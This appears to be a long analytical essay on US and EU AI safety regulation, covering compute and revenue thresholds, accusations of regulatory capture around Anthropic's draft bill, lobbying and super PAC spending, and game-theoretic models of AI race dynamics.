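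The extra cost to a leader could be even lower, because leaders already do much of what these laws require. The major laboratories test their models before release, as thezvi points out. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). If complying with a law costs $15 million and a leader already does four-fifths of the work, the law adds $3 million to the leader's costs and $15 million to those of a newcomer starting from nothing. But the leader's existing work may not satisfy the law exactly. Anthropic, for example, wrote a framework for SB 53 in addition to its own safety policy.

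Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports the view of David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He says these fixed costs suit big laboratories with a single family of models but would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses are building. That would be a strong objection to a law that required a full assessment of every model. But Anthropic's framework (2026) would require a new safety document only for a model that was materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones in a listed area of risk, or that had materially weaker safeguards, so a company wouldn't need one for each ordinary custom model.

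The Townhall opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that liability would be fairer to newcomers than audits, because audits are a fixed cost, whereas damages depend on what a product does. This is true, but liability deters a small company less than a large one. A start-up with $20 million in assets that causes $1 billion of harm can pay only 2 percent of it, and its owners know this in advance. Amodei wants both audits and liability, and says that complying with safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

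Maximum fines can also be larger for newcomers relative to their sales. The EU caps fines at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with €50 million in sales could be fined 30 percent of its turnover, while the largest companies could be fined at most 3 percent. California's limit is $1 million for every large developer, which gives Google little financial reason to comply.

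### A fixed threshold gets older every year

In 2023 a training run of 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier. Frontier training compute has since grown four- to fivefold a year, or about a hundredfold in three years. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for the leading models.

Smaller companies can increasingly afford training runs that exceed a law's original compute threshold. If a dollar buys a third more compute each year, as Korinek and Vipra's figures imply, a run that costs $14 million today will cost about $3.4 million in five years. A law written for a handful of laboratories could then apply to hundreds of companies unless someone raises the threshold or adds another condition.

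Raising the threshold creates a different problem, because better algorithms also make dangerous capabilities cheaper to reach. Suppose that a model first becomes able to help design a biological weapon at 10^27 FLOP. The time before a developer can produce the same capability below a legal threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until below 10^26 FLOP | Time until below 10^25 FLOP |
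|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The threshold should rise if the law is meant to regulate only the leading companies, but fall if it is meant to cover a particular danger.

A compute threshold can miss a model close to the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 was only one to four months behind the frontier when it appeared, yet it would probably have fallen below even the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Sacks considers far too low. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). The later training that turned it into R1 added some more, but probably not enough to reach 10^25.

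*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other measures that lawmakers can use, including benchmark results, revenue, and the number of users or parameters. Each has a practical drawback. Revenue is easy to check, but a laboratory can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. Research spending, the measure proposed in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, identifies rich newcomers earlier than revenue does but misses followers that spend little.

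A capability threshold is the most direct measure of danger. Anthropic expects that one may become necessary as dangerous models take less compute to train. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to compute limits for pacing. But a developer has to test a model to find out whether it crosses such a threshold, so even developers of harmless models would bear some of the cost. A short public test could screen out most harmless models. The EU considers both compute and capabilities, because the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

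Companies may also respond to a threshold by staying just below it, which economists call bunching. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees. It found that unusually many firms had just under 50 employees. It estimated that the laws cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour, partly because productive firms stayed too small.

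An AI company might stop growing for the same reason. Suppose it makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales and would owe $15 million a year in compliance costs once its revenue passed $500 million. It would need another $150 million in annual sales to recover those costs. But a company whose revenue triples every year would pass through this range within a few months, so it has little reason to stay below the threshold. Bunching is more likely among specialised developers that grow slowly and have no plans to reach the frontier.

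### Did Anthropic's lobbyists seek a threshold that would catch start-ups?

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft safety bill among members of Congress (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). The next day Sacks published a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

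Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei published his second essay on pacing. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him asking whether Amodei was unaware of what his lobbyists had been pushing for. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews gives more of the argument in *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*. Sacks said the practical effect was to cover as many smaller models and companies as possible, and that a start-up fine-tuning an open-weight model of 10^25 FLOP "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

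Sacks is right about the number, which Anthropic had already published. Its June framework and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* both propose 10^25 FLOP, but they also require the developer to have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. That condition matters more to start-ups, because a company that spent $14 million on a training run would fall far below both figures.

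It is less clear whether the draft bill kept this condition. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the condition as part of the June framework. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Alex Bores, a critic of the draft, also thought it closely matched the framework. These statements suggest that the condition survived, but they don't prove it. If the draft dropped the condition, Sacks's charge would be much stronger.

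His claim about fine-tuning is more speculative, as his word "presumably" indicates. It would be most plausible for companies that are no longer small. For example, a coding company with $600 million in AI revenue that fine-tunes a large open-weight model would meet the money condition. If fine-tuning counts as developing the model, the company would have frontier duties for a model that someone else built, while a start-up making the same changes would have none.

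Anthropic has answered the general accusation of regulatory capture by pointing to exemptions for small developers in bills it supported. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, responded to criticism of the company's draft AI safety bill, and the newsletter thezvi reprinted his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He made four points, about the override of state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm needed to trigger that power, and whether the draft reflected the summer's incidents, and none concerned the compute threshold. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates complained (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

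Those advocates thought the bill was too weak. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal judge that a disaster was imminent, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. Under the October draft, developers would not have needed the government's approval before each release, so Sacks's comparison of other federal testing plans to a "DMV for AI" doesn't fit it well. DMVs are the American driver-licensing offices, known for their queues.

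OhmyNews argues that a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would have been enough to regulate the frontier companies. With the money condition in place, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 would not affect small start-ups. It would mainly exempt large companies that train models well below the frontier, some of which compete with Anthropic. That could give Anthropic a reason to prefer the lower threshold, but the example of R1 also gives a safety reason to prefer it.

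### Who pays the auditors, and who answers for a modified model?

Under the leaked draft, AI companies could pay their auditors directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result, so auditors would still have an incentive to please them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the draft did not require auditors to be licensed by the government. He expected them to compete by offering the easiest and cheapest audits. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the Great American AI Act would require licensed auditors.

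Licensing auditors should make audits more reliable, but it could also make them more expensive if few organisations qualify. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature market for independent evaluation doesn't yet exist. If evaluators have more work than they can handle, they may serve their biggest customers first, and a newcomer could wait months for an audit that the law requires.

Anthropic's framework mentions government money or an industry fund as ways to keep evaluators independent. An industry fund could also help newcomers. Suppose ten developers each need a $5 million audit and split the $50 million bill in proportion to revenue. If together they earn $100 billion, a developer with $50 million in revenue would pay only $25,000. The leaders would pay nearly all of the bill, and no company would choose or pay its own auditor.

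Deciding who is responsible for a modified model is a problem that money can't solve. Suppose a foreign company publishes a dangerous model and an American start-up removes its safeguards. If the start-up inherits all the original developer's duties, it may have to produce safety evidence about training it never saw. If it inherits none and the foreign company is out of reach, nobody has an enforceable duty to test the modified model that Americans use.

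The EU's one-third rule doesn't fully solve this, because removing safeguards can take very little compute. A better rule might depend on what a modification does. The start-up could be responsible for testing the dangers it might have increased and rely on published tests for the rest. Most fine-tuning, such as teaching a model to handle insurance claims in a company's style, would then require little or no extra work.

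### What happens when the follower is exempt?

Exemptions address the concern that safety laws would crush small start-ups, but they make a law less useful if exempt developers can build equally dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier California bill aimed at the most expensive models, in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous.

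Townhall argues that regulation is unnecessary for competition because open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a law that covers only the leaders would leave a gap in safety, because about four months after a leader had to test a new capability and report its risks, anyone could download a similar model from a developer with fewer duties. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 was four to five months behind the overall frontier but beat leading American models in blind tests of one kind of programming.

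A safety law that covers only the leading developers could lose much of its protection. Suppose three leaders and six followers can all build a dangerous model, and each has a 2 percent yearly chance of a serious accident without safety duties and a 1 percent chance with them. With no law, the expected number of accidents is 0.18 a year. A law covering all nine developers would cut this to 0.09. A law covering only the three leaders would cut it to 0.15, achieving a third of the possible reduction.

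These probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out one benefit of regulating the leaders first. Their reports can warn everyone else what is coming. For instance, when a leader reports that its model can discover software vulnerabilities, companies have a few months before followers catch up, which may be enough for some urgent repairs. But Anthropic's framework says that the most important defences against biological and cyber attacks, such as stockpiles and disease surveillance, take years to build.

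In 2026, the revenue exemptions covered few American challengers near the frontier. Of the six companies closest behind Anthropic and OpenAI that August, Google, Meta and Alibaba are far too large to qualify. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and California counts the revenue of affiliated companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek are the most likely to have revenue below $500 million, but American states would struggle to enforce their laws against them anyway. The number of exempt challengers could grow quickly as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to reproduce.

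Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by paying for a newcomer's compliance instead of waiving it. A start-up with a potentially dangerous model would have the same core duties as Google, but the government or an industry fund would cover the cost of testing. This wouldn't help if the start-up lost months waiting for results, so the law would also need to set a deadline for the evaluators. Open-weight models remain the hardest case. A government laboratory can test a foreign model for free once it is public, but by then people have already downloaded the model and the laboratory can only warn them about it.

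## Are the leading laboratories shaping the rules in their own favour?

All the leading laboratories try to influence AI rules, but they don't all want the same ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta have mostly resisted binding state laws, while Anthropic has supported some. There is little evidence that any of them has won a rule that keeps newcomers out. There is stronger evidence that companies have weakened or blocked rules, though it is usually hard to tell whether a rule failed because a company opposed it.

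### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

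| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
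| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately delaying official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They cited, for example, the EU's AI Act, where companies had pressed for a broad open-source exemption and a higher compute threshold. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI developers had no market to protect because they had not yet made their products pay, an argument that is now out of date. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a reasonable point.

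A former congressional staffer suggested a subtler motive, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do because they would avoid new expenses while their competitors had to catch up. This would be a mild form of raising rivals' costs, and a company could do it while sincerely believing that everyone ought to follow its practices.

Interviews like these can identify how companies try to influence policy, but they can't measure how often companies succeed. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. They also named 14 goals for regulation but broadly agreed only on preventing harm. That disagreement makes capture harder to establish, because anyone alleging it first has to say what the public interest requires.

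In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs, and found 249 instances of them.

The count depends heavily on which articles the team read. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports that the team found by searching around the time of major AI summits and negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. For the revolving door, the figures were 24 and 5 percent.

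Deciding what to count also took a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the mechanisms, such as exaggerating what AI can do or ignoring an existing law, may be bad conduct without changing any regulation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so the 249 instances are better read as reported behaviour that could contribute to capture.

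In the 100 articles, the industry's most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. A company that wanted a licensing system to shut out its competitors would be unlikely to use either argument.

The third study concerns the written comments that American agencies invite when considering a new rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI policy proposals and requests for information to find out whether companies use their technical knowledge to dominate the evidence that regulators see.

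Companies cited fewer sources than most other groups. In the study's statistical model, a typical business comment cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited laws about three times as often as the businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a possible division of labour, in which companies make informal arguments and their associations make the legal ones.

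They conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators just by supplying information in public comments. But they counted what people submitted and did not measure whether agencies acted on it. Their business category also covers companies of every kind, so the results reveal little about OpenAI or Google in particular. A company with good access to officials may not need to put its best arguments in a public comment.

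### Lobbyists and election money

Industry employs far more AI lobbyists than its critics do. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. In Europe, 77 percent of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry.

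Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying expenses rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each company spent about $3 million in 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta. But Meta also lobbies on privacy, child safety and competition law, and its disclosures don't separate out the money spent on AI. Companies also don't have to report which side of a bill they took, so the figures don't show what they asked for.

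The 2026 elections show more clearly what the money was for, as two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
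| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's head Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money was not spent on elections. This keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but the condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift for other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns. Brockman's donations were also his own, not OpenAI's, so neither network is simply the political arm of a laboratory.

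The difference in success rates is misleading, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They spent much more on the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Bores's race alone accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million spent on primaries.

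Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in June even though more AI money was spent supporting him than opposing him. Leading the Future got the (result) it wanted but lost a planned $25 million donation from Brockman, who withdrew it after strong objections from OpenAI employees. He had already given the same amount earlier in the year. Public First had more success with Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and won a seat in Congress. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

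Neither side could count on its candidates to support its positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation. On the other side, Bores criticised the safety bill that Anthropic drafted in October.

Even so, money is probably more effective at stopping laws than at passing them. In practice a federal AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so 41 senators can block one. NDTV Profit points out that access to a few lawmakers can therefore be enough to block a bill or water it down. If the two networks bought equal influence, Leading the Future would have the advantage.

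### What the four companies asked for

The companies' positions have changed over time, sometimes a great deal.

| Company | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensing agency (2023), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), mandatory national rules (2026) | Parts of the EU AI Act (2023), California's SB 1047 (2024), separate state rules (2025) |
| Anthropic | SB 53 and the EU code (2025), its own federal framework (2026) | The first version of SB 1047 (2024), a federal ban on state AI laws (2025) |
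| Google | The EU code and a national law overriding state laws (2025) | A single AI agency (2023), SB 1047 (2024) |
| Meta | Voluntary commitments to the White House (2023) | SB 1047 (2024), the EU code (2025) |

Critics who accuse the laboratories of wanting to shut out competitors often quote Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency, but in May 2025 he told the Senate that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful AI. Google had already opposed a single AI agency in June 2023, preferring to leave AI to existing regulators. If the leading companies ever planned to use licences against newcomers, two of the largest, OpenAI and Google, had abandoned or rejected the plan by May 2025.

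In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Lobbyists for Google, Meta and other large technology companies reportedly supported the ban. Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. So the largest technology companies don't always get the rules they want, even when several agree.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported, moving back towards its 2023 position. According to UA.News, the main dispute between the super PACs was whether federal rules should override state ones. A strict national law would add to the duties companies already have in California, but a mild one that overrode state laws could leave them with fewer. In either case, a company could truthfully say that it had supported regulation. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public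 are much less supportive in private.

Some of the most important dealings between laboratories and governments do not involve legislation. In June 2026 an American export-control order suspended Anthropic models, and the government lifted it after negotiating with the company. In March a federal judge had temporarily sided with Anthropic in a separate dispute over the Defense Department's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

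An administration under Anthropic's control would hardly have done either of these things. But private negotiation can favour large companies. A well-known laboratory can reach senior officials and pay lawyers while its models are suspended, whereas a start-up in the same position might run out of money first. Outsiders also find it harder to judge a negotiated settlement than a published rule, because they may not know what each side gave up.

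### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation against a single laboratory in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay arguing that people were right to be somewhat afraid of AI. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

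Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense. He also pointed to the revenue exemption in SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. He added that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard to separate state laws.

The reply is convincing about start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Anthropic wants more of them, because they buy access to Claude. But if a start-up trains a competing model, Anthropic would benefit from its failure. The revenue exemption is a better answer for start-ups of this kind, at least until their revenue is too high to qualify.

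Sacks's claim about cause is the weakest part of the accusation. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills, many of them about matters such as faked images or automated hiring that have little to do with Anthropic's warnings. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, more than a year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Anthropic may have encouraged some legislators, but it is hard to see how it could have been principally responsible for all this activity. (Sacks's later complaint, about the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's proposals, is at least specific enough to check.)

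Accusations of capture can also be self-interested. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors who accuse others of capture when it suits their own business. Sacks is a technology investor, and many investors would gain from lighter regulation. But a commercial interest doesn't make Sacks wrong or Anthropic's warnings false.

### Capture by preventing rules

The opposite charge is that the industry captures policy by keeping regulation weak. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared it.

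Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety research to shape the rules in their own favour. A company develops its own tests for dangerous capabilities and promises to take precautions if a model fails them. It then presents this work as evidence that the industry is behaving responsibly, but adds that the science is too young for binding law. Policymakers come to rely on the company's tests and expertise, and voluntary standards replace legal ones.

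Their examples come from three of the leading laboratories. In 2023 OpenAI encouraged the American government to focus on developing methods for testing AI, which were still "nascent". In 2024 Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the immaturity of such testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Google told the EU that privacy-protecting techniques, which it wanted developers to prioritise, would make it harder to comply with some of the AI Act's proposed rules on data.

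But the companies may be right about the science. A law that requires a bad test could waste money and create false confidence, so even a company that wanted regulation would have good reason to say so. Yew and Judge accept that the techniques may offer real protection. A company would look more suspicious if it kept saying that testing was too immature for legislation while using the same tests to assure the public that its models were safe.

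The reaction to SB 1047 is more direct evidence. The bill applied only to the most expensive models, yet large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might", according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. AI Now is a critic of the industry, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did all oppose the bill. If they had mainly wanted to burden smaller competitors, they might have supported it and asked for a lower threshold.

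The record fits Dean Ball's view, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that large technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to protect themselves from competitors. He says they have more often used existing rules to their advantage, and cites Lina Khan's account of Amazon growing by working around antitrust law. Ball supports this broad generalisation with only one example. It is also in tension with Macedoni and Weinberger's finding that larger firms across the economy are more likely to support stricter rules.

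Newcomers can seek favourable treatment too. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Mistral, a French start-up. Cédric O, a former French minister with a stake in the company, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act. Mistral was trying to catch up with the leaders, and the exemption would have helped it compete. It would also have left a company close to the frontier with fewer safety duties.

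*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that weak AI regulation results mainly from governments' own fear of losing an AI race. American policymakers worry that China will dominate AI, so they remove safeguards that might slow American companies down. On this account, they could choose deregulation even without lobbying.

These explanations are hard to separate because companies promote the same fear. Wei and colleagues report, from one interview and a press article, that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulating AI so that the United States can win an arms race with China. A senator who votes against a safety bill for this reason may have been persuaded by a company or may already have believed it.

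### Two cases put to the test

Carpenter and Moss test for capture by establishing what the public interest requires, whether policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and whether the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of that move. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 are useful to compare because they concern similar rules in the same state.

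SB 53 introduced requirements that the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It is reasonable to assume that these requirements serve the public interest, though evidence could show otherwise, for example if the reports cost a great deal and prevented nothing. On that assumption, the law did not move policy in the wrong direction. If anything, it was too weak, because its maximum fine was low.

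Someone who thinks that states should not regulate AI at all would see any state AI law as a departure from the public interest. But capture would also require that SB 53 gave Anthropic an advantage. The law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If compliance cost $15 million a year, as in the earlier illustration, that would be 3 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and a far smaller share for Google or Meta. The law is unlikely to have kept anyone out of the market.

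Anthropic did act on purpose, but its effect on the bill is doubtful. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, and in June an expert group appointed by the governor recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, days before the legislature passed it. The endorsement may have helped in the final stage. Public First's later support for Wiener's campaign can't have influenced a law that was already in force, though other legislators may learn from it that bills like his attract donors.

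Anthropic's motive for supporting SB 53 cannot be established from the public record. A company afraid of AI would have supported the bill, and so would one that wanted its competitors to bear costs it already had. Internal documents might distinguish the two motives. So might Anthropic's choices when safety and profit conflict, such as whether to support a safety rule that would cost it more than its rivals.

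OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 comes closer to capture. The bill aimed to make developers of the most expensive models assess catastrophic risks before release. The California legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month, and the state had no comparable law until he signed SB 53 a year later. If the public interest required these assessments, policy clearly moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.

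Opponents of the bill argued that it would discourage open-weight models and slow useful research, and that Congress should regulate such risks instead. If they were right, the veto served the public and was not regulatory capture, however hard OpenAI had lobbied for it.

OpenAI's intention is easier to establish than Anthropic's, because OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing the bill and said that the bill could slow progress. The evidence does not show whether this opposition influenced the veto. Google, Meta, prominent investors and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing it, the danger from smaller models that the bill left out, was not OpenAI's main objection. He might have vetoed it without hearing from OpenAI. Records of his office's meetings could help show whether the company changed his mind, but a private conversation may leave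 no record.

OpenAI argued that AI safety belonged in federal law. Congress had passed no such law by December 2026, and OpenAI's president had given $25 million to a group that wanted light federal rules. If Congress votes on a bill that requires audits and sets serious penalties, OpenAI's lobbying on it will be better evidence of what the company wants than its September call for national rules.

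## Why might fear of being overtaken make a laboratory less careful?

While a laboratory spends time making a model safer, its rivals can catch up. If coming first is valuable enough, a laboratory may take fewer precautions than it would without competition, even if it takes the danger seriously. Most economic models of AI races predict that laboratories will be less careful when rivals are close. These predictions count against the critics' fourth claim, that competition does not make AI less safe, but they depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to test.

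### How a lead pays for safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

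A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can do one of two things:

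- It can stay behind. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects s × (1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then expects slightly less than s − Δ.

The follower does better by overtaking if s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ / e. The leader therefore keeps its place only if its safety level, s, is no higher than Δ / e. With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and hostility (e) of 0.6, for example, its safety level can be at most 0.5. If it chose 0.8 instead, the follower would expect 0.32 from staying behind but almost 0.5 from overtaking.

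If complete precautions would delay a model by a year, a three-month lead corresponds to Δ = 0.25.

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are extreme because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The numbers are less useful than the pattern, in which the leader stays ahead throughout and cuts corners because it would otherwise lose its place.

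The follower is even less careful than the leader. In the example with a lead of 0.3, its safety is 0.2, just low enough that it would overtake the leader if the leader took any more precautions. This does no harm in the model, since only the winner builds anything, but in reality the follower would probably release its AI too.

### Hostility, numbers and information

To compare different kinds of race, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ means that skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less, which makes the race safer. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

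| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

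The race is safest when the teams know nothing about where they stand. Skipping a precaution changes who wins only if a rival is very close, and a team that knows nothing has no particular reason to think one is. Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to this position in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public benchmarks have since given laboratories a much better idea of where they stand, although the benchmarks don't cover rivals' unreleased models.

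Information about rivals can also calm a race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states competing for a dangerous military technology. They find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in the race, but harder when they discover they are close. The same should apply to companies if a small lead is worth a lot to them.

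### Can rivals hold back without being forced to?

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and adjust, which gives them more chance to cooperate. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, share the benefits of success and the losses from failure, gain little by cheating, and lose little if a rival cheats.

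Suppose two laboratories earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns 2 and its careless rival earns 9. A laboratory that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p expects 10p + 2(1 − p) from being careful and 9p + 4(1 − p) from being careless, so being careful is the better choice if p is above two-thirds. If the careful laboratory earned 3 instead of 2 when its rival was careless, p would only need to be above one half. But if a careless laboratory earned 11 instead of 9 when its rival was careful, being careless would earn more whatever the rival did.

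With a payoff of 11 for cheating, the example becomes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated. People often describe the AI race this way, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison. A shared danger can change the payoffs, because a company that races may destroy its own profits along with everyone else's.

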